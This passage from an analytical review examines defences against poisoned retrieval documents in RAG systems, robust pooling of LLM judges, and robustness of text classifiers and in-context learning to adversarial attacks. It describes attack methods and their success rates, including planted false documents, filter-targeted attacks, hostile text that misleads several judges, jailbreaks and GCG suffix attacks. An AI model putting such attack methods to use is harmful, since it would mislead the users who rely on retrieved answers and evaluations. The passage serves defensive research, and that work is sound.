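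Let $z_i$ be the vector that represents document $i$ after the program has subtracted the average shift. The ten vectors must then sum to zero. If one document is malicious, with vector $z_p$, the average of the nine good vectors is $-z_p/9$. The theorem requires the length of this average to exceed $\frac{k}{k-2k'}\Delta$, where $k$ is the number of documents, $k'$ is the number of malicious ones and $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any two good vectors. With $k = 10$ and $k' = 1$, this means

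$$\frac{\|z_p\|}{9} > \frac{10}{8}\Delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|z_p\| > 11.25\,\Delta.$$

The malicious document's distance from the overall average must therefore be more than eleven times the largest distance between any two good documents. Almost any method would find an outlier that extreme. If no document is malicious, the good vectors average exactly zero and the condition fails, so the theorem never applies to clean input.

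The experiments are better evidence for RAGSentinel than the theorem is. Quan and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at particular parts of the filter, and the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose only from 8% to 11%. These attackers knew the method but had no access to the encoder. The encoder used in the tests is publicly available, so a real attacker could guess which one it was and practise on a copy. Quan and colleagues list defence against an attacker who can query the encoder as an open problem.

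Tan and colleagues say that PRA-RAG relies only on most of the combinations being clean, so it appears at first to need no separation. With one malicious document in eight, 35 of the 56 three-document combinations are clean, but with two, only 20 are, which is no longer a majority. The same arithmetic, applied to pairs, gives the breakdown point of the Hodges–Lehmann estimator. For triples drawn from a large number of documents, the limit is about 21% malicious documents. The main tests poisoned a nominal 20% of eight documents, which is between one document and two.

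But a clean majority doesn't guarantee that the combination at the centre of the ball is clean. The ball must contain 29 combinations, and one malicious document contaminates 21. The ball could contain all 21 and only eight clean ones, with a contaminated combination at its centre. To rule this out, Tan and colleagues later assume that clean and contaminated combinations are geometrically separable after all.

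PRA-RAG's certificate also guarantees less than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which an attack can move the final embedding, but does not guarantee a correct answer. On Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) for Vicuna-7B, another open model. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a similarity of zero, so limits of this size allow an attack to change the meaning almost completely. The main experiments used several published attacks, but none designed against PRA-RAG.

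ReliabilityRAG makes a more natural version of the assumption. An attacker who wants a particular false answer has to contradict the true one somewhere, and the checker checks for such contradictions. If the checker never made mistakes and most of the documents were good, the largest consistent set would be the set of good documents.

The theorem in Shen and colleagues covers an imperfect checker only if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious. With eight good documents and two malicious ones, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between good documents less than about 6% of the time. This limit falls as the number of documents grows, but the theorem holds only when that number is large. The checker they chose is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so it may not meet the condition. Their simulations assumed 5% false alarms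 and up to 40% missed contradictions, and malicious documents rarely got through until about three in ten were malicious.

The proof also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. In practice, wording that gets past the checker once will probably do so again when it is checked against another document with the same correct answer. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that exploited a weakness of this kind. When the malicious document ranked first, it was among the selected documents in 72% of cases, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall (it was 58%, compared with 55% under the ordinary attack), because the wording that got past the checker also made the false answer less persuasive. Shen and colleagues tested only one such attack, on one model and one set of questions, and they call for tests of more sophisticated attacks.

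Voting over fragments provably works when the search returns a single document, but Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction reduces its usefulness too much. When the search keeps several documents, a malicious one can get in without ranking first, which leaves a gap in the guarantee. The researchers also report that the defence remained effective against a new attack they built, which rewrites a whole document in fluent prose.

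### Questions that need two documents

Suppose somebody asks where the director of a film was born. One document names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace without mentioning the film. A model can answer if it reads the two documents together, but if it reads them separately it will reply "I don't know" both times.

Statistics has no equivalent of this loss when the task is to estimate a centre. Averaging ten weighings in pairs and then averaging the five results gives exactly the mean of all ten. A robust method loses efficiency because of how it combines the pieces, not because it divides the data. Regression comes closer, because a single reading can't determine a line. But any two good readings with different $x$ values will give an estimate of the line, while answering the question about the director requires one particular pair of documents.

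Larger groups help only a little. If the two documents are placed at random among the ten, they land in the same group 11% of the time with groups of two and 20% with groups of three. With two groups of five, this rises to 44%, but there are then only two votes, and one malicious document can tie the vote. Pathmanathan and colleagues object to RobustRAG because it needs every useful document to be sufficient by itself.

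Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, but two of the later papers also ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Tested by | Model | Natural Questions, undefended | Natural Questions, RobustRAG | HotpotQA, undefended | HotpotQA, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 71 | 64 | 73 | 57 |
| Quan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 67 | 76 | 55 |
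| Quan and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 69 | 63 | 71 | 55 |
| Tan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 61 | 67 | 55 | 57 |
| Tan and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 67 | 48 | 55 | 44 |

In tests by Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG lost 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions and roughly ten points more, 16 to 21, on HotpotQA, whose questions need two documents. The results of Tan and colleagues are less clear. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG gained accuracy on both sets, though less on HotpotQA, and with Vicuna-7B it lost more on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. Reading each document in isolation probably hurts on questions that need two, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The two sets also differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would test the same questions twice, once with both facts in one document and once with the facts in two.

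Isolation can reduce protection as well as accuracy. If few documents can answer a question alone, an attacker has few good votes to overcome. Quan and colleagues found that attacks with planted false documents succeeded against RobustRAG 23% to 34% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions. Undefended systems were also easier to attack on HotpotQA, but RobustRAG stopped a smaller share of the attacks there.

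Defences that remove documents avoid part of this problem, because the model reads the remaining ones together, but both of the necessary documents still have to survive. ReliabilityRAG may drop them at the start, since neither produces an answer by itself, and Shen and colleagues did not test it on a dataset such as HotpotQA. RAGSentinel does not need each document to produce an answer by itself, but it keeps at most half the documents. With Mistral-7B it lost 5 points on HotpotQA and 2 on Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B it lost 15 and 7, and with Qwen-2.5-7B it lost 2 and 6.

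Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and taking a vote on each. To find where a film's director was born, the model would first vote on who directed the film and then on where that person was born. Both votes would have to be right, so the guarantees would weaken with every step. If each step had RobustRAG's 38% certified accuracy on RealtimeQA and the steps were independent, about 14% of two-step answers would be certified.

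## What does robust averaging cost when the inputs are scores from language models?

A panel of model judges loses little accuracy on clean scores when a robust average replaces the mean. In tests by Acharya and colleagues, the error rose by at most 6.4%, and typically by about 1%. The loss is small partly because the judges make many of the same mistakes, and no average can remove a mistake they all share.

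### The geometric median

Judges usually grade an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so judge $i$ returns a list of $d$ numbers, $y_i$. RoPoLL pools these lists with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^N \|z - y_i\|.$$

With one quality this is the ordinary median. With more there is no general formula for it, so a computer finds it by the same reweighting as for an M-estimator, starting from the mean. Each judge's weight is

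$$w_i = \frac{1}{\max(\|z - y_i\|,\, \eta)},$$

where $z$ is the current estimate and the tiny number $\eta$ prevents division by zero. A judge's pull (its weight times its distance) is therefore always 1, so a wild score pulls no harder than a reasonable one.

Suppose three judges grade an answer on two qualities from 0 to 4. Two of them return (3, 2) and (2, 3). The third returns garbled output, which counts as (0, 0). The mean is 1.67 on both qualities. Starting from the mean, three rounds of reweighting give 1.94, 2.09 and 2.17, and further rounds converge to the geometric median, 2.21. The third judge's share of the total weight falls from a third to 12%. Moving its scores to (−1000, −1000) would leave the geometric median at 2.21 but lower the mean to −332.

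The geometric median uses the direction of each score from the centre and ignores its distance. Direction tells us more when there are more qualities, so efficiency rises with $d$. For large panels with independent normal errors, it is

$$d\left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)^2 \left(E\left[\frac{1}{r}\right]\right)^2 \qquad (d \ge 2),$$

where $r$ is the distance of a judge's scores from the truth in standard deviations. This gives 79% for two qualities, 88% for four and 91% for five, compared with 64% for the ordinary median.

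### Tests on thirteen judges

Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three from 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared the pooled scores with reference scores on three benchmarks. For HelpSteer 2, people graded answers on five qualities from 0 to 4. HelpSteer 3 records people's preferences between two answers. UltraFeedback covers four qualities, but its reference grades come from GPT-4 rather than people.

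The researchers then gave each judge's scores on an answer up to a 50% chance of being replaced with bad ones. They tried four kinds of bad score and a control with harmless noise.

| Replacement scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| None (clean data) | Error 0.01% to 6.4% higher, with a median of 0.9% |
| All zeros | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
| Every grade flipped, so that 4 becomes 0 | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
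| Each grade set at random to the top or bottom of the scale | About 19% lower error at 30% corruption |
| Grades far outside the scale | Error 10 to 1,000 times lower |
| Correct grades plus normal noise | Slightly higher error |

On clean data, using the median of language models' scores instead of the mean adds less error than it would if the models were independent judges. With three independent, equally accurate judges and normally distributed errors, the median's typical error would be 16% higher than the mean's. If all three judges share half of the error variance, the difference drops to 4%, because neither method reduces the shared error.

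The 19% gain comes from one panel on one benchmark, HelpSteer 2, where the error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Acharya and colleagues also stress that this panel beat a single judge 18 times its size. That judge's error under the same corruption was 1.55, so the panel beat it even with the plain mean.

The geometric median helped much less against zeros and flipped grades, probably because bad scores of these kinds agree with one another. Suppose three judges are otherwise perfect and each returns zeros with probability $p$. If one fails, the geometric median is exactly right, and the mean is off by a third of the correct grade. If two fail, the geometric median is zero, which is worse than the mean. Over many answers, the geometric median has the lower root-mean-square error only if $p$ is below 1/6. At 30% corruption, two or more of the three judges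 fail on 22% of answers. Acharya and colleagues instead describe both kinds of corruption as "mean-preserving", but zeros preserve the mean only if the correct grade is zero. In their own simulation, 40% zeros pulled the mean about 40% of the way to zero.

Extreme scores that arise at random rarely err in the same direction. Suppose a panel has one accurate judge and two bad ones, whose scores are equally far from the truth in directions at right angles. The geometric median is then off by 30% of that distance, and the mean by 47%. The geometric median can therefore be a better choice than the mean even when most of the panel is bad, as long as the bad scores are scattered.

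The noise control confirms that the mean is slightly better when errors are unbiased. Acharya and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that their gains come from resisting bias, but it doesn't show what kind of errors real judges make. They call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step. The natural failure they did measure, garbled output, hardly needs a robust average. The software can detect when a judge's reply is unreadable and leave that judge out, as the researchers did in their clean tests.

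### What the theorems prove

Acharya and colleagues prove that one faulty judge can bias the mean without limit, however large the panel. In the proof, that judge's score grows in proportion to the size of the panel, so it ends up far outside the rating scale. Clipping scores to the scale would prevent this. On a scale from 0 to $K$, a share $\varepsilon$ of bad scores can then bias the mean of each quality by at most $\varepsilon K$, or 0.4 points when a tenth of the scores are bad and the scale runs from 0 to 4. In a large sample, the same share of bad scores can bias a median by 0.14 standard deviations. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of about one point, that is about 0.14 points, roughly a quarter of a point less than for the clipped mean.

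The most dramatic experimental result also depends on scores outside the scale. At 40% corruption on HelpSteer 2, the mean had an error of about 4,951 points and the geometric median had an error of 9.2. Both estimates are useless, because any estimate within the scale would be off by at most 4 points on each quality, or 8.9 points in total distance over all five. Clipping the scores to the scale would have reduced the error more than replacing the mean with the geometric median did.

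The theorem on the geometric median itself is weaker than the abstract suggests. For any positive $\beta$ below $1/2 - \varepsilon$, it states that

$$\|\hat y - y^\star\| \le \frac{1-\varepsilon-\beta}{\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon-2\beta}}\;\sigma\left(3.6\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{8\log\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)}{\beta}}\right)$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-N\beta^2/2}$. Here $y^\star$ is the correct list of grades and $\sigma$ measures the noise of a competent judge. The panel size $N$ affects only the probability. For three judges, five qualities, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the theorem guarantees an error below $13.5\sigma$ with a probability of at least 6%, which is no use in practice.

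The paper also gives a lower bound of order $\sigma(\sqrt{d/N} + \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon))$, which rests partly on the two-point argument. The upper bound doesn't shrink as judges join the panel, so, contrary to the abstract, the two bounds don't match on the term $\sigma\sqrt{d/N}$. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they also say an earlier version of the theorem was incorrect.

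Their assumptions are too weak to guarantee that the median matches the mean, because they require a competent judge's errors to average zero but not to be symmetric. Suppose every judge is one point too low two-thirds of the time and two points too high otherwise. As the panel grows, the mean approaches the correct score, but the median settles one point too low. If the errors are symmetric, standard large-sample theory gives the missing rate on clean data.

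### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

If every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\gamma$, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\gamma\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}.$$

The effective panel size, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the panel. It cannot exceed $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the average correlation between judges. Acharya and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At 0.49, three judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and all thirteen would be equivalent to only 1.9. At 0.71, the figures are about 1.2 and 1.4.

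Those figures are correlations between raw scores, though, and the formula needs correlations between errors. Two perfect judges would have perfectly correlated scores and no errors. The paper also measures whether each judge came within a set distance of the reference grades, which is closer to a measure of error. The correlations between judges on this measure are 0.45 to 0.53. Three judges are then equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, so the conclusion still holds.

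Kim, Garg and colleagues found similar dependence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. This is probably somewhat too high, because any error in a human rating affects the differences for all the models. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

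*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to nine judges from seven model families. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extends the work to 32 judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same calculation for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data.

| Source | Judges | Average correlation between errors | Effective panel size |
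|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | 3 | 0.45 to 0.53 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 (implied by the panel size) | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The effective size of a panel depends on what it is used for. When Li and colleagues measured how well their panel of 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion, rather than the majority view, it was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people.

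### Votes among similar models

Agreement among judges is much weaker evidence that they are right when their errors are dependent. On one of Kohli's data sets, where nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, the majority was right 72% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors are matters of opinion, because the reference was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli chose to include items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

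More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached, and on most data sets the best single judge beat the whole panel. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 91%. However, the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. Finding the best judge also requires some known correct answers.

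Dependence also weakens robust averages by making it more likely that most judges fail at once, since these averages protect only against a bad minority. Suppose each of three judges fails on 10% of answers. If they fail independently, at least two fail on 2.8% of answers. Now suppose that on half of all answers the judges either all fail or all succeed, while on the other half they still fail independently. The correlation between failures is then 0.5, and a majority fails on 6.4% of answers. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. A majority of thirteen independent judges would fail about once in 10,000 answers, but with these shared failures it would fail on 5%.

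Hostile text can make several judges fail together, since every judge reads the same answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that seven-model committees cut the success rate of attacks on one vulnerable judge from 74% to 19%, but that up to 63% of attacks transferred from one open model to another.

If all the judges overrate long answers by half a point, their scores look just like those of accurate judges grading slightly better answers. No judge stands out, so the mean and the geometric median are both half a point too high. Document voting has the same weakness, because a single model writes all the answers that go into the vote.

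Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the answer is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families lowered $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The first term depends only on how often each model errs, so a more independent partner may not help if it makes more mistakes.

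Picking the most accurate judges is also not enough, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Li and colleagues did better by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two with weaker ones. On all four of their data sets, this raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. They selected and tested the panels on the same items, so gains on new items may be smaller.

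## What is lost when a model is made robust to altered words within a text?

Text classifiers usually lose about a percentage point of accuracy or less on ordinary text when developers make them robust to altered words. Image classifiers often lose far more, and a large loss has been proved unavoidable for some tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from what the attacker may change. The proof concerns attackers who can change every feature of the input a little, while most attacks on text change or add a few words.

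### Attention as a weighted average

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token by a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors layer by layer. The central step in each layer is attention, which computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. If token $j$ has vector $v_j$ and attention weight $a_j$, and the weights add up to 1, this average is $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$.

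Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, point out that this is a least-squares estimate. It is the $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j \|v_j - z\|^2,$$

because setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j a_j (z - v_j) = 0$. Attention is therefore a weighted mean and has the mean's weakness: a single token with an extreme vector can pull the result any distance.

Their remedy is to replace the squared distance with a loss $\rho$ that grows more slowly, as in an M-estimator. The calculation then repeats the step

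$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\rho'(r_j)}{2r_j}, \qquad r_j = \|v_j - z\|.$$

Each token keeps its attention weight but also gets a second weight that shrinks with its distance from the current estimate. Three rounds are usually enough, and no round can increase the total loss. (This guarantee requires $\rho$ to be concave as a function of the squared distance. The published lemma asks only for a non-convex function, which is too broad, but every loss in the paper meets the stricter condition.)

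Hou and colleagues tried the plain distance, Huber's loss and the minimax concave penalty (MCP). Apart from a constant factor, MCP gives the weight $\max(1/r - 1/\gamma,\, 0)$, so, like the biweight, it gives no weight to tokens more than a distance $\gamma$ from the current estimate. Suppose three tokens have the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 and the attention weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and an attacker has changed the value of a fourth token, which has weight 0.1, to 10. Ordinary attention returns 1.92, but would return 1.02 over the three unaltered tokens alone. Starting from 1.92 with $\gamma = 4$, MCP gives 1.05 after one round and 1.01 after three.

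The contamination fraction here is the share of attention that altered tokens receive, which can be much larger than their share of the text. If one token receives 60% of the attention, an attacker who controls its vector controls the result under any of these losses. The attacker may also be able to increase that share, because the model computes the attention weights from the same tokens.

The new layer needs no retraining. Hou and colleagues added it to several small language models that sort news stories by topic, then attacked the models with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes.

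| Model | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 19.7% |
| BERT, plain distance | 94.2% | 23.8% |
| BERT, Huber's loss | 94.2% | 24.2% |
| BERT, MCP | 93.2% | 39.2% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 94.1% | 42.1% |
| BERT, MCP and adversarial training | 94.0% | 56.8% |
| ALBERT | 93.0% | 20.6% |
| ALBERT, MCP | 93.8% | 48.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.4% | 13.0% |
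| RoBERTa, MCP | 93.7% | 24.4% |

MCP lowered BERT's clean accuracy by one point and slightly raised that of the other models. These results are better than MCP's statistical efficiency would suggest. When estimating a single number with normally distributed errors and $\gamma$ at four standard deviations, MCP is only 45% efficient, which is worse than the median. But the tokens of a news story are not repeated measurements of one quantity, and a classifier can choose the right topic despite a good deal of error in $z$. The vectors also have many dimensions, and such estimators are often more efficient in high dimensions, as the geometric median was.

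The protection is less certain than the clean accuracy. RoBERTa gained 11 points under TextFooler but less than 2 under another attack, TextBugger. Hou and colleagues also chose the value of $\gamma$ that gave the best results. On the chatbot Vicuna, the Huber version reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak to 1.8%, but the attacker had prepared those jailbreaks against the undefended model. This low rate also doesn't show that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions well. The extra rounds increased BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

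Hou and colleagues hoped to see large models trained or fine-tuned with the new layer. The later studies discussed below examine other influences on robustness, such as the number of layers and adversarial training (training on attacked examples), rather than the loss inside attention.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which any robust classifier must lose accuracy on unaltered inputs.

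The task is to guess a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d = 10{,}000$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$, where $\eta = 0.03$, and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of them all has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifiers therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

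Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$. This hardly affects the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, but it moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features then predicts the label correctly only 0.1% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most

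$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. At 95% clean accuracy the limit under attack is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof turns on inputs whose strong and weak features point to different labels. On clean data this happens 5% of the time, and the weak features are then right. A classifier with a 1% error rate can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack the conflict occurs 95% of the time, and now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it still sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and its accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$.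 (Going against both kinds of feature when they agree would only waste its allowance of errors.)

This resembles the two-point argument for contaminated data, since the attack makes inputs from one class look like inputs from the other. More training data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for one standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both, a loss of about five points in clean accuracy.

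Their experiments on real photographs showed a larger loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 41.9%. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures gave 84.7% clean accuracy and 37.6% accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there was little training data, but as the data increased, the advantage disappeared and eventually became a loss.

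*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern across 18 image classifiers, where smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the change needed to fool a classifier is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. This is weaker evidence for a trade-off, because the classifiers differed in many other ways.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

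Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the conflict disappears if the classes are well separated. They measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel value. If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign each image to the class with the closest member. A change smaller than $r$ can't bring an image closer to the wrong class than to the right one, so this classifier makes no mistakes with or without such an attack.

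Yang and colleagues then measured the separation between classes in four sets of images, after removing a few duplicate or very noisy images from two of them. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. The separation was three to seven times the size of the usual attack in three of the sets and 36 times in the fourth. The artificial task has no such separation, because its normal distributions overlap. They conclude that the trade-off on real images comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

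The theorem is correct, but the measurements don't rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the artificial task, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attacker's shift of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is proved for that task. With thousands of noisy features, almost any two inputs differ a lot in at least one of them. Separation in a sample guarantees that some classifier handles those inputs robustly, but it is weak evidence that a classifier can do the same for new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

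Even the best robust method in their own experiments was less accurate than ordinary training, reaching 86.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 93.9%. That was with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, which improved clean accuracy for all the robust methods they tried it with. The robust networks fitted their training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

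For text, the separation between classes depends on how distance is measured. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" differ by one word but belong to different classes, so an attacker who could change any word could also change the correct answer. TextFooler therefore limits how many words it changes and requires each replacement to be close in meaning to the original.

### A few large changes or many small ones

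In robust statistics, an attacker may change a few observations by any amount, whereas the attacker in the artificial task may change every feature, but only slightly. Protection against one can be useless against the other. I show this with three simple classifiers for the artificial task, using the same numbers as before, with 10,000 weak features.

| Classifier | Clean inputs | Every feature shifted by 0.06 | One feature changed by any amount |
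|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the weak features' signs | 99.2% | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |

A specialist in robust statistics would choose the majority vote, which loses less than a point on clean inputs and withstands a gross error. But it fails when all the features shift together, as the median and Huber's estimator would. Statisticians want an estimate to move when all the readings move, because that normally means the true value has changed.

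Adversarial training against small shifts leads to the third classifier, which ignores the weak features and depends entirely on one observation. It loses more performance on unaltered data than a robust estimator does, because it has to give up most of the useful information in the input, while a robust estimator only gives less weight to readings that look extreme.

Attacks on text fall between these two cases. Swapping synonyms changes a limited number of words, each by a limited amount. Adding meaningless tokens to the end of a message is closer to gross contamination, because the added tokens can be anything while the original words stay the same.

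### Models that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. These examples correspond to the sample in statistics, and an attacker may be able to choose them.

Even true examples can mislead a model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, had GPT-2 models complete a sentence about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport. All of them answered "tennis", but they switched to "basketball" when the prompt began with enough repetitions of the true statement that Nadal is not good at basketball. The 12-layer model switched after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven.

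To explain this, Li and colleagues studied simplified transformers whose attention is linear. Such a model with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent, a method that improves an answer in small steps, on the examples in the prompt. It starts from what it remembers from training. The attacker supplies $N$ copies of an example that is almost identical to the question but lies just across the boundary between the two classes, so its correct label is the opposite one. The error is at most

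$$c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)^L,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, $x$ is $Nd/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of examples per prompt in training.

More hijacking examples raise this bound and more layers lower it, but adding layers soon makes little difference. If $x$ is 0.5, the term $(1 - x/L)^L$ is 0.50 for one layer and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. The GPT-2 results may therefore be partly due to advantages of the larger models other than depth.

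Rejecting outliers would not help here, because every example in the prompt is adversarial and they are all consistent with each other. The only conflicting information is what the model has already learned. Contaminated data pose the same problem once half the readings are bad, because a reliable estimate then requires information from outside the sample.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) considers the opposite case, in which the examples are clean and the attacker alters the question. For a family of tasks with normally distributed features, Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially trained on many tasks, can handle a new one robustly with no further training. As the numbers of training tasks and examples grow, its error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier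 could achieve. Ordinary training generally does not reach this minimum, even with unlimited data.

The price in clean accuracy is visible in the formula for the best classifier. If the features are independent, and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$ in the positive class, its best weight is

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's strength. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.4 and variance 0.04. Both means are two standard deviations from zero, so the features are equally informative. The best weights for clean data are 2 and 10, but the large weight on the second feature is dangerous, because a small shift in that feature has a large effect. If the attacker can move the input a total distance of 1.07, then $\tau = 1$ and the weights become 1 and 0.38. The first classifier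 is 99.8% accurate on clean inputs and 15% under attack. The second is 98.4% accurate on clean inputs and 84% under attack.

Kumano proved that this loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited tasks and examples. The loss disappears only if all the features that help distinguish the classes have the same variance, because $\tau$ then reduces every weight by the same proportion. When the attacker can cancel nearly all of the difference between the classes, robust prediction also needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while ordinary prediction needs one.

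Kumano also tested transformers with ordinary attention on pictures from classes they had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance over five runs, and accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These attacks were on pictures, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a language model would lose on text.

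### Adversarial training on text

The most extensive evidence for text comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The Pythia models had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly changes them to make the classifier fail.

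Model size alone was not a reliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

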